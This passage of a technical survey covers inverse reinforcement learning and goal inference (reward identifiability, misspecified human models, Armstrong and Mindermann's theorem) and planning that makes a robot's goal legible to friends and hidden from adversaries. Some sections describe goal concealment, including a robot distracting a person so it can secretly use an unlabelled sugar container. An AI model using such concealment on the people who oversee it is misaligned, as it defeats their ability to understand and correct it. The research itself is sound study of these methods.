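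This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state (zero for states where the process ends), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The change never affects which policies are optimal. It does not affect noisily rational behaviour either, because that behaviour depends only on the differences in Q(s, a) between actions, and the change lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in a state.

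A reward function is identifiable if the available evidence could distinguish it from all other candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between rewards would stay hidden even with unlimited data. They let the reward for an action depend on its outcome, which creates another kind of ambiguity. Reward can then move between an action's possible outcomes without affecting behaviour, as long as the action's average reward stays the same, a change they call S′-redistribution.

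For example, suppose a person with shaky hands who reaches for a cup is equally likely to grasp it or knock it over. If grasping it is worth 10 to them and knocking it over is worth 0, reaching is worth 5 on average. Reaching is also worth 5 on average to someone with equally shaky hands who values knocking the cup over at 10 and grasping it at 0. If each could instead have a glass of water worth 4 to them, both would still reach for the cup.

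The table gives some of the results that Skalse and colleagues proved.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and changes to steps that the actor can never reach |
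| Noisy choices between pieces of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free choices between pieces of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps, rescaling and, in some environments, other changes that keep rewards in the same order |

An observer can learn more from noisy choices than from error-free ones, because the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is. With β at 1, a person choosing between pieces worth 2 and 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the better piece is worth 5, they pick it 98 per cent of the time. Someone who never errs would pick it every time in both cases, so the observer would learn which piece is better but not by how much. This advantage depends on people's errors following the formula exactly and on the observer seeing each choice many times.

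### When the ambiguity matters

These hidden differences do little harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where it watched the actor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that all the rewards that fit the behaviour lead to equally good plans in that environment if the actor is optimal, noisily rational or entropy-maximising.

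But suppose a robot with a steadier grip, which grasps the cup 90 per cent of the time, takes over from the person with shaky hands. The robot's reach is worth 9 to someone who wants the cup and 1 to someone who wants it knocked over. The robot should reach for the cup in the first case and fetch the water in the second, even though the person's earlier behaviour is the same in both.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new one. The result requires that rewards can depend on outcomes, and in this example common sense would rule out the odder preference. It is still a problem, because use in new environments is one of the main reasons to infer a reward function instead of copying the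 person's actions.

Watching the actor in more than one environment helps narrow down the goal. Given a cup with a large handle, a person who wants the cup will still reach for it, while one who wants to knock it over will now take the water. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each provides information that the other lacks. Most sources from a single environment lack similar information, so the researchers recommend collecting data from several environments. Tests that try to distinguish between the possible goals of language models use the same idea.

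### Not knowing how people go wrong

Seeing the actor in more environments does not help an observer who lacks a correct account of the actor's mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a record of what a person would do in every possible situation. This observer could predict the person perfectly but would still have to work out what the person wants.

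To infer a person's goal from their behaviour, a program needs a model of the person's mistakes, and better prediction does not supply one. The most accurate prediction of a bad chess player's moves includes the blunders. That is enough for a program that only has to imitate the player, but one meant to help the player win has to treat the blunders as mistakes, not as evidence of what the player wanted.

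A model is misspecified if it differs from the thing it should represent. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans gave examples of this in inverse reinforcement learning. One involved long-term plans, such as a student studying every night to do well in a test. An observer who sees only a few of those nights, or whose model covers only a short time ahead, could easily conclude that the student studies for pleasure.

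The opposite error is to credit a short-sighted person with foresight. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the distant one, or more. Chan and colleagues compared several kinds of irrationality on random decision processes and a driving task. Using the wrong model of the person harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrationality did. An observer with the right model could sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

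### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed why an observer cannot learn both a person's goals and their way of making mistakes from the same behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the person's whole policy and has to split it into these two parts.

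Any reward function fits a person's behaviour if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy the person follows. This one-line proof shows that behaviour rules out no goal unless the observer assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about learning without assumptions.

They pick out three rival explanations that fit any policy. The table applies them to a hand that steps left on every square.

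| Explanation | How the person chooses | The person's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for stepping left, 0 for stepping right |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for stepping left, 0 for stepping right |
| Indifferent | Steps left whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

The rational explanation replaces the person's real reward function with one that rewards whatever they do, so nothing they do can count as a mistake. The indifferent explanation uses Ng and Russell's zero reward again. Steady behaviour is no longer evidence against it, because when the planner is unknown, an indifferent actor can behave in a perfectly regular way.

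Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the correct explanation also produces an opposite explanation, which describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants and fails to get it just as reliably as the real person succeeds.

A machine that acts on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

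### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function recovers the policy with very little extra code. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does", so all three are close to the shortest possible length.

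Choosing the simplest explanation cannot separate the correct one from its opposite either, because a planner that minimises reward takes no more code than one that maximises it, and reversing the sign of every reward adds almost no code.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. The argument covers languages in which short programs can perform basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, as they can in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time and found that these do not remove the problem.

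They also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the three in the table, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices people would pay, but an explanation of their wishes must also include how much of each price was a mistake. Nobody can prove the conjecture without a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem. Even if the conjecture is false and the correct explanation is among the shortest, its opposite is about equally short.

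### The assumptions that people already make

A natural reply is that people infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. The 12-month-old infants who expected a circle to take an efficient path had no proof that it was rational. If people can infer goals using ordinary assumptions about each other, a program could use those assumptions too.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept most of this. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but a program that starts with a few of them might learn the rest from data. The theorem therefore does not rule out goal inference, but somebody has to supply the starting assumptions.

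If people get what they want more often than chance would allow, the most absurd explanations, the anti-rational and indifferent ones, are wrong. This very weak assumption does not rule out the rational explanation, under which every mistake was something the person wanted. To reject that explanation, an observer has to decide which actions were mistakes, and people agree much less about this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

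Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player with a full house, which only four tens could beat, who calls after her opponent has been betting confidently. If she wants the money, she must think he is unlikely to have four tens. If she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she must have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. Her call is therefore consistent with two opposite goals. Someone could watch how she plays when she knows his cards, but drawing a conclusion from that still requires assumptions about her. An observer could also examine whether she based her decision on the cards or on his manner, but would then have to know which parts of her thinking refer to the cards and which to him.

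### How much a small error can matter

If some model of people is unavoidable and none will be perfect, it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that it does not always do so, but they also found conditions under which it does.

Their negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any model of human behaviour, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every state, but whose actions lead the observer to the wrong reward function. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

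In an example from Hong and colleagues, actions and the reward parameter θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and people with a low θ prefer low numbers. If the observer sees someone choose 0.9, it infers a high θ. But this person has a θ close to 0 and a quirk, an enormous preference for numbers very close to 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, yet 0.9 is still their most likely choice. Hong and colleagues consider such cases improbable because the quirk has to coincide with the actions that the observer happens to see.

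Their positive result is a limit on the expected error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D.

D measures how far the model's predictions differ from what the person does, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls as θ moves away from the value that best explains it. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average. If c is 0.01 instead, the limit is 2, which does not narrow down a θ between 0 and 1.

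The limit holds only if c is positive for every action, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it must never become more likely again. For example, making chocolate better should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues studied.

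They derived limits on D for particular biases, including a wrong discount factor, but the limits are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 in the model and 0.89 in the person, D could be as high as 9. A model that far off could give the person's actual choices probabilities thousands of times too low.

The experiments were more encouraging. In simulations, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Some simulated people moved through grids while underestimating the chance of slipping or caring too little about the future, and others were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate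 of the landing pad's position improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the trained imitation.

The test with real players varied the model in only one way, by mixing a wrong model with a right one in different proportions. Other models that are equally close to the players' behaviour might do worse. The observer also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and knew the rest of the reward.

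### Theorems for every possible reward

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the same question without restricting the reward in this way. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate:

- An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the person departs from it in any way.
- An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, provided that the person takes the best action most often in every state and every action has some chance. The short-sighted person in the grid fails this test.
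- To rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, the same observer can be wrong only about β. A wrong β does no damage because it merely rescales the inferred reward.

None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes. This result assumes that the inferred reward must have exactly the right optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate thought a slightly wrong discount factor would probably give similar policies.

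Two years later, Skalse and Abate returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured how wrong an inferred reward function is by its distance from the true one, which is 0 when the two rank all policies identically and 1 when they are opposites. They proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the probabilities of outcomes, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. At that distance, one reward function is almost no guide to the other.

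Potential shaping explains how a tiny error in the discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose Φ is 1,000 for one square. With the right discount factor, the actor loses on leaving the square exactly what they gained on entering it. If the discount factor is wrong by 0.01, 10 points fail to cancel on every visit, which can outweigh everything else the actor cares about. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe for every reward function.

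Skalse and Abate also proved that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. For example, someone who barely prefers the red cup and someone who barely prefers the blue one behave almost identically, but their rewards are at opposite ends of the scale because the distance ignores the strength of preferences. Mistaking one reward for the other matters less here than the distance implies, because neither person minds much which cup they get.

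These theorems do not contradict the results of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate object that squared error in θ is a poor measure of similarity, because multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces a large error without changing any preference, while two tiny rewards can be close together and still be opposites. But the main difference is what the observer already knows. A slightly wrong model does little harm when only the position of a landing pad is unknown, but no guarantee is available when the reward could be anything. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples, as long as the true reward is not excluded.

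### Choosing what holds up under every reward that fits

Most methods for learning rewards pick one reward function that fits the data and plan as though it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits and choosing the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss. For planning, the loss is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy would under the same reward function.

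The robot with the steady grip can use this method. Reaching for the cup is worth 9 or 1, depending on what the person wants, and the water is worth 4.

| Robot's choice | Loss if the person wants the cup | Loss if the person wants it knocked over | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch the water | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reach with a probability of 62.5% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |

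The robot gets the best guarantee by choosing at random, with somewhat more weight on the cup. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining loss, here 1.875, the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If this loss is too high, the designer knows that the robot needs more evidence before it acts.

This kind of caution differs from the worst-case planning in inverse reward design. It measures losses separately under each reward function, so it needs no reference point, but it counts missed opportunities as losses. In the lava example, where lava may be worth +10, 0 or −10, the direct path loses at most 8, while the detour loses up to 12 if the lava is worth +10. A robot that had to pick one of the two paths would therefore cross the lava. If the designer ruled out the +10 value, the detour's largest loss would fall to 2 and the robot would take it.

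The method assumes that the true reward is among those that fit, which requires a correct model of how the person behaves. Lazzati and Metelli can relax this requirement somewhat by assuming only that the person comes within a certain amount of the best possible reward, without specifying which mistakes the person makes. Allowing for larger mistakes lets more reward functions fit, which weakens the guarantee. The calculation can also be hard. Their algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a single illustrative experiment.

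### Learning from behaviour with known goals

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, address the problem of unknown mistakes without having to specify how people plan or why they fail. They train a program on examples in which the goal is already known. Each example contains recordings of someone's behaviour on a task and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training reduces the average squared error of these predictions.

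This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the labels provide information that behaviour lacks. If everyone in the examples reaches to the left when they want the object on the right, the network can learn that a reach to the left means the person wants the object on the right.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible true rewards given the behaviour. As in Ramachandran and Amir's result, planning with this average gives the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the network can represent this average, training finds it, and the labelled states cover everywhere the machine might go. It also assumes that later behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples, with the same kinds of people, tasks and mistakes.

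They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means ending no closer than at the start. One trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

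The amount of data needed depended on the task. When demonstrators circled a wrong position, the method scored 0.93 on a simple reaching task with the full data set, but 0.50 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each. On the harder task of picking up and placing an object, the same reduction lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. Most failures occurred because the robot found places in the gaps between labelled states where the predicted reward was wrongly high.

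All the demonstrators were programs, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. With real people, researchers would have to know the goal behind each recording. They could assign goals to volunteers, but people may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own. If the volunteers also exaggerate their movements for the camera, the network will later treat people who are just doing a job as if they were trying to teach it.

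## Planning for friendly and hostile observers at once (2009 to 2026)

Reaching for a cup is a single movement, but many jobs, such as loading a truck or cooking a meal, consist of separate actions. An actor can choose these actions and their order so that a cooperative observer can infer its goal or an adversarial observer cannot. It has to work out what each observer will infer from the sequence, some of which the observer may not have seen.

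### Recognising a goal with a planning program

Planning programs usually describe the world as a list of facts that can be true or false. Each action has a cost, a set of facts that must be true beforehand, and a set of facts that it changes. A goal is also a set of facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes them true. Programs for recognising other agents' goals used to rely mostly on handmade libraries of typical plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with an ordinary planner. The observer, a program, receives some of the actor's actions, possibly with gaps. It keeps a goal as a candidate if one of the lowest-cost plans for that goal contains the observed actions in the right order.

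In one example, an actor rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and each word takes at least 14 actions. The program is given three of the actions. For each word, it uses a planner to find the shortest sequence that includes those three actions. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14, so the program rules out the other two words.

This test assumes a perfect actor, so a single wasted move can rule out every goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner instead compared two costs for each goal G: the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

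P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

where β is again the rationality parameter. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into probabilities for the goals.

Suppose a person at the bottom of a grid can move up, left or right, and each step costs 1. Three doors are four rows up, one straight ahead and the others two columns to its left and right. The person's first step is up. The table shows the calculation with β = 1 and equal prior probabilities for the doors.

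| Door | Cheapest route with the observed step | Cheapest route without it | Δ | P(O given the door) | Probability of the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Ahead | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 27% |

The step up is efficient for all three doors, so Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which compares the route so far with the shortest possible route, would leave the doors equally likely. Ramírez and Geffner's formula makes the door ahead more likely because starting in any other direction would have added two steps to the route there.

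The formula is an approximation because it uses only the shortest plan on each side and leaves out how many such plans there are. Ten of the 15 shortest routes to the left door begin with a step up, so someone who picked one of them at random would step up first two thirds of the time, but the formula gives a probability of one half.

The new formula does not rule out every goal when an actor moves inefficiently. In another example, an actor wanders across a grid without following a shortest path to any goal. After six steps, Δ is 3.17 for one goal and 0.83 for another. The 2009 test would reject both, while the new formula ranks the second higher.

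The program has to solve two planning problems for each goal, so a version of the block task with 20 possible words required 40. When the observer saw half of the actor's actions, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan always had the true word among its most likely answers, but took 24 minutes on average. A faster planner that stops at the first workable plan took less than a minute, but its most likely answers included the true word only 54 per cent of the time. A computer generated all the behaviour in these tests. The method also assumes that the actor and the observer know the same initial facts about the task and that the outcome of every action is certain. A later extension to uncertain outcomes, *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, still gives the actor and observer the same model of everything except the goal.

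### Changing the surroundings

Someone who controls an actor's environment can make the actor's goal easier to infer without changing the actor or the observer. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) gave this problem its name. It measures an environment by its worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an actor can take along an optimal route to its goal before the route rules out the other goals. To lower this number, the paper's method calculates which of the actor's possible actions to remove.

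Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) illustrate the idea with an airport. Suppose travellers enter a hall at (0, 0) and walk to a gate at (3, 4) or one at (−3, 4), each seven steps away, moving one square at a time. A traveller can walk straight up the middle for four steps before turning, so the worst case distinctiveness is 4. If the airport puts a barrier at (0, 1), directly in front of the entrance, travellers have to turn left or right at once. The worst case distinctiveness falls to 0, and both gates are still seven steps away.

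The barrier works only on travellers who take a shortest route. A traveller willing to waste two steps can go left, then up four squares, then right to (0, 4). After these six steps, both gates are still possible. Without the barrier, the longest ambiguous walk for such a traveller is also six steps, so the barrier makes no difference to the worst case. It would help staff direct passengers who are in a hurry, but a thief could easily take the detour to hide which gate he was heading for.

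Keren and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the measure to actors who waste steps, deliberately or not. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* (2016) covers observers who miss some of the actor's steps, and its method improves a place through the choice of where to put sensors. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, studied actions with uncertain outcomes.

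### Observers with limited sensors

An actor that cannot change its surroundings can still choose its actions according to what the observer's sensors will register. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) used one method for both hiding and revealing a goal. In their example, a robot builds either chairs or tables, and the observer learns the type of each part the robot holds. Both products need legs, but only chairs need seats. The robot therefore reveals its goal if it picks up a seat first, but it could still be building either product if it starts with the legs.

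The observer in this framework keeps a list of all the states the world could be in, without calculating probabilities. After each observation, it replaces the list with the states the robot could have reached from a listed state by an action that would have produced that observation. Several actions can produce the same observation, so the list may be long. A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and the final list contains states that satisfy at least k of the possible goals. It is j-legible if the states on the final list satisfy at most j of them.

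These definitions apply only to the final list, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives the whole record after the robot has finished. The chair example is about timing, which the definitions don't cover. By the time the chair is complete, the robot has held a seat, whichever part it started with. For the observer to still consider a table possible at the end, the record would also have to fit a finished table, so the robot might have to pick up a table surface as well.

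Hiding a goal often requires extra actions of this kind. In one problem with stacked blocks, a standard planner achieved the goal in six actions. A plan that kept three goals possible took 12, and the last six moved blocks around after the goal was complete. An observer who expects efficient behaviour might find this suspicious, but the framework's observer treats a wasteful plan like any other. Kulkarni and colleagues also assume that the adversary does not know how the robot computes its plans. If it does know, they suggest adding randomness to the search.

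Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of plan with a real robot that adds sugar to a cup while a person watches. The person knows about the labelled salt and sugar containers, but not that a third, unlabelled container also holds sugar. To hide what it is adding, the robot distracts the person by asking them to stir, then uses the unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar. The researchers did not measure what people inferred.

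### What EXPSPACE-complete means

Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable within that limit. No method can therefore solve all cases with memory that grows only polynomially, such as with the square or cube of the description's length.

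The problem is hard because the planner must account for what the observer considers possible. Ten facts that can each be true or false give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states of the world. The observer may consider any set of these states possible, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such sets, a number with 309 digits. A plan may have to pass through a vast number of them before it reaches a suitable one. The computer doesn't need to store all the sets at once, and each takes only one bit per state, so memory exponential in the number of facts is enough.

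This result concerns the worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. The researchers' search first tracks only a small part of the observer's list and considers more of it if that fails. They ran only the first stage, which solved most of their test problems, each with between 12 and 43 facts. Finding a plan that hid the goal took 32 to 56 seconds on average, depending on the type of problem, and finding a legible one took 14 to 383 seconds. The program found no legible plan for four of the 35 problems, because the robot's actions alone could not rule out enough goals.

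### One plan, two observers

A footballer may want to show a teammate where the ball is going while misleading a defender. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, looked for plans that do both. The observers have different sensors, and the actor knows what each observer's sensors can register.

In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the four are at factory A and two are at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The cooperative observer has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each package came from, but the adversary cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the cooperative observer still has four possible pairs. If it takes both from A, the cooperative observer knows which two they are, while the adversary still has six possibilities.

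Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the number of goals the friend considers possible from the number the adversary considers possible, then dividing by the total number of goals minus one. Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, the highest possible, and taking one from each scores (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. The truck can score 1 only because it can choose which packages to take. If it were instructed to deliver one from each factory, it could score at most 0.4.

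A designer can also require a plan to leave the adversary with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j. If all goals are equally likely, the adversary can then identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, and the friend with a probability of at least 1/j. This guarantee holds for observers who use only their lists of possible goals. A pragmatic adversary who knew about the friend's barcode database could reason that the truck would take both packages from the same factory to make its choice clear to the friend. That would leave two possible pairs instead of six, and raise the adversary's probability of identifying the right pair from 1/6 to 1/2.

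The truck can inform one observer without informing the other because the barcodes distinguish packages that look the same to the adversary. If the adversary had the same prior knowledge as the friend and its sensors could distinguish everything the friend's can, it would rule out every goal the friend ruled out, and no plan could score above zero. The actor therefore needs the friend to have some advantage, such as an agreed signal or a better vantage point.

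The researchers tried two ways to find such plans. The first turned the task into an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and found the best plan of a given length. It scored highest on three small problems, such as moving around an eight-by-eight grid, but could not run on three larger ones. The second searched until it found a plan that met the minimum standards. On the larger problems its average scores were between 0.24 and 0.36, and it exceeded the 20-minute limit on seven of 90 problems. The observers in all these tests were lists of states, so the tests did not measure how well a person would follow the signals or see through the disguise.

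### Rewards that depend on what the observer believes

Kulkarni and colleagues' planners count the goals that remain possible and ignore how likely each one is. They also assume that the actor knows what every action will do. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) relaxed both restrictions with observer-aware Markov decision processes, which Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) describe in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*. Such a process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but adds

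- a set of types, which are the possible goals, intentions or abilities that the observer considers;
- a belief function, B, which gives the probability that the observer assigns to each type after a history of states and actions;
- a reward function, R(s, a, b), which depends on the observer's belief b as well as on the state s and the action a.

In most cases, Miura and Zilberstein calculated B with Baker and colleagues' model of how people infer goals. The designer then chooses R according to what the actor should convey. For legible behaviour, R penalises how far the observer's belief is from certainty about the true goal. For behaviour that merely makes sense, R penalises the probability the observer assigns to the actor moving at random, a possibility that Dragan and Srinivasa's model left out.

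Deciding whether some policy can reach a given total reward in a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete if the observer uses Bayes' rule. PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, though they may take a very long time. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion action sequences, but a computer can examine them one at a time and remember only the current one and the best result so far. The problem is not necessarily easier in practice than Kulkarni and colleagues', because the description here lists every state and limits the number of steps, while in their framework a short list of facts describes an enormous number of states and a plan can be extremely long.

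Lepers and colleagues extended the process to observers who see only part of the action. The actor knows the full state and what the observer sees, so it can track the observer's belief. They proved the problem remains PSPACE-complete. Their version also lets the observer infer things that change over time, such as the actor's next move.

They tested the extension in simulated mazes. In one, the observer could see the actor only in a single row between the start and three possible goals. An actor heading for the left goal went to the leftmost visible square, then stepped out of sight and came back several times before going on. Each appearance raised the observer's belief in the left goal. This took about two more moves than the shortest route, while signalling the middle goal in a similar way took about eight extra moves.

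A person might instead think the robot was stuck. The simulated observer considered only the three goals, so the wasted moves cancelled out, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's model.

In another maze, the actor had a fifty per cent chance of being seen in each visible square, and it chose a longer route with more of these squares. A third maze revealed a flaw in a reward for predictable actions. The actor stopped in a hidden corner and kept trying to move down, because the observer thought it was somewhere else and correctly predicted "down" each time. It reached its goal only after the researchers added a penalty for each move.

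### Where the observer stands

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) takes into account the observer's position, which most legibility scores ignore. The program converts the robot's path into the flat image the observer would see, and scores the path in that image. If two bottles stand side by side in front of the robot, a person beside the robot can barely see its hand swing out sideways. The farther bottle looks higher to that person, so the program makes the hand swing upwards instead.

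The program also allows for objects that block the view. While the hand is hidden, the observer estimates its position from where it disappeared and how long ago. When the hand reappears, the observer's inference depends on where it comes out, not on the path it took while hidden. Changing the hidden part of the path therefore cannot improve the score, so under the same limit on cost the program makes that part straight and puts the detour where the observer can see it.

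Nikolaidis and colleagues showed people videos that stopped at three points. At each stop, people said which goal they thought the robot was heading for and how confident they were. In the first study, with 94 usable responses, a dot moved behind a screen with a small window. The new path, which passed the window, scored significantly higher than a legible path that missed it. In the second study, 196 people saw the dot from the side, and the new path scored higher again (p = .040). But scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot moved down towards its target and some viewers thought it was changing goals.

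The third study used a simulated robot arm and had 278 responses from two viewpoints. People guessed right 44 per cent of the time with the new motion, up from 20 per cent with the old, but still below the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two bottles at random. The researchers concluded that changing the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggested moving the robot's head and torso as well.

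### Several fields of view

Yammanuru and colleagues combined limited views with mixed motives. Each observer in their model sees one region of a flat space and has a motive between −1 (most hostile) and 1 (friendliest). The task is to find the path that maximises a weighted sum over all observers. Each friend adds their legibility score to the sum, and each adversary adds one minus their score, weighted in both cases by the strength of the observer's motive. Each score uses only the part of the path that the observer can see.

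Their program, DUBIOUS, repeatedly varies a path at random and shifts it towards the better variations. Against an adversary, the path can either approach a decoy goal or stay out of sight. The table compares paths from DUBIOUS with a straight line in three simulated scenes. The aim is high legibility for the friend and low legibility for the adversary.

| Scene | Straight line: friend | Straight line: adversary | DUBIOUS: friend | DUBIOUS: adversary |
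|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap; motives 1 and −1 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend (1) sees part of what the adversary (−0.25) sees | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Adversary (−1) sees part of what the friend (0.25) sees | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.369 | 0.368 |

In the first scene, the robot passed through the friend's view and avoided the adversary's. The adversary's probability of zero for the true goal overstates this success, because Yammanuru and colleagues assign zero to any observer who sees nothing. A real observer would keep its initial beliefs.

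In the other two scenes, the robot could not hide its goal from the adversary without also making it less clear to the friend. In the second scene, the program's path scored 0.540 on the researchers' own objective, lower than the straight line's 0.431 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.442) = 0.571. This is probably because the program optimised a slightly different function, which rewards making a decoy look likely. In the third scene, where the adversary mattered more, the program's path beat the straight line by 0.724 to 0.680.

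The program assumes that every observer stays still and that the actor knows each one's motive and field of view. It has no limit on cost, and its legible paths became more extreme the longer it ran. The researchers stopped it after 1,000 rounds.

### Legible plans from standard planners

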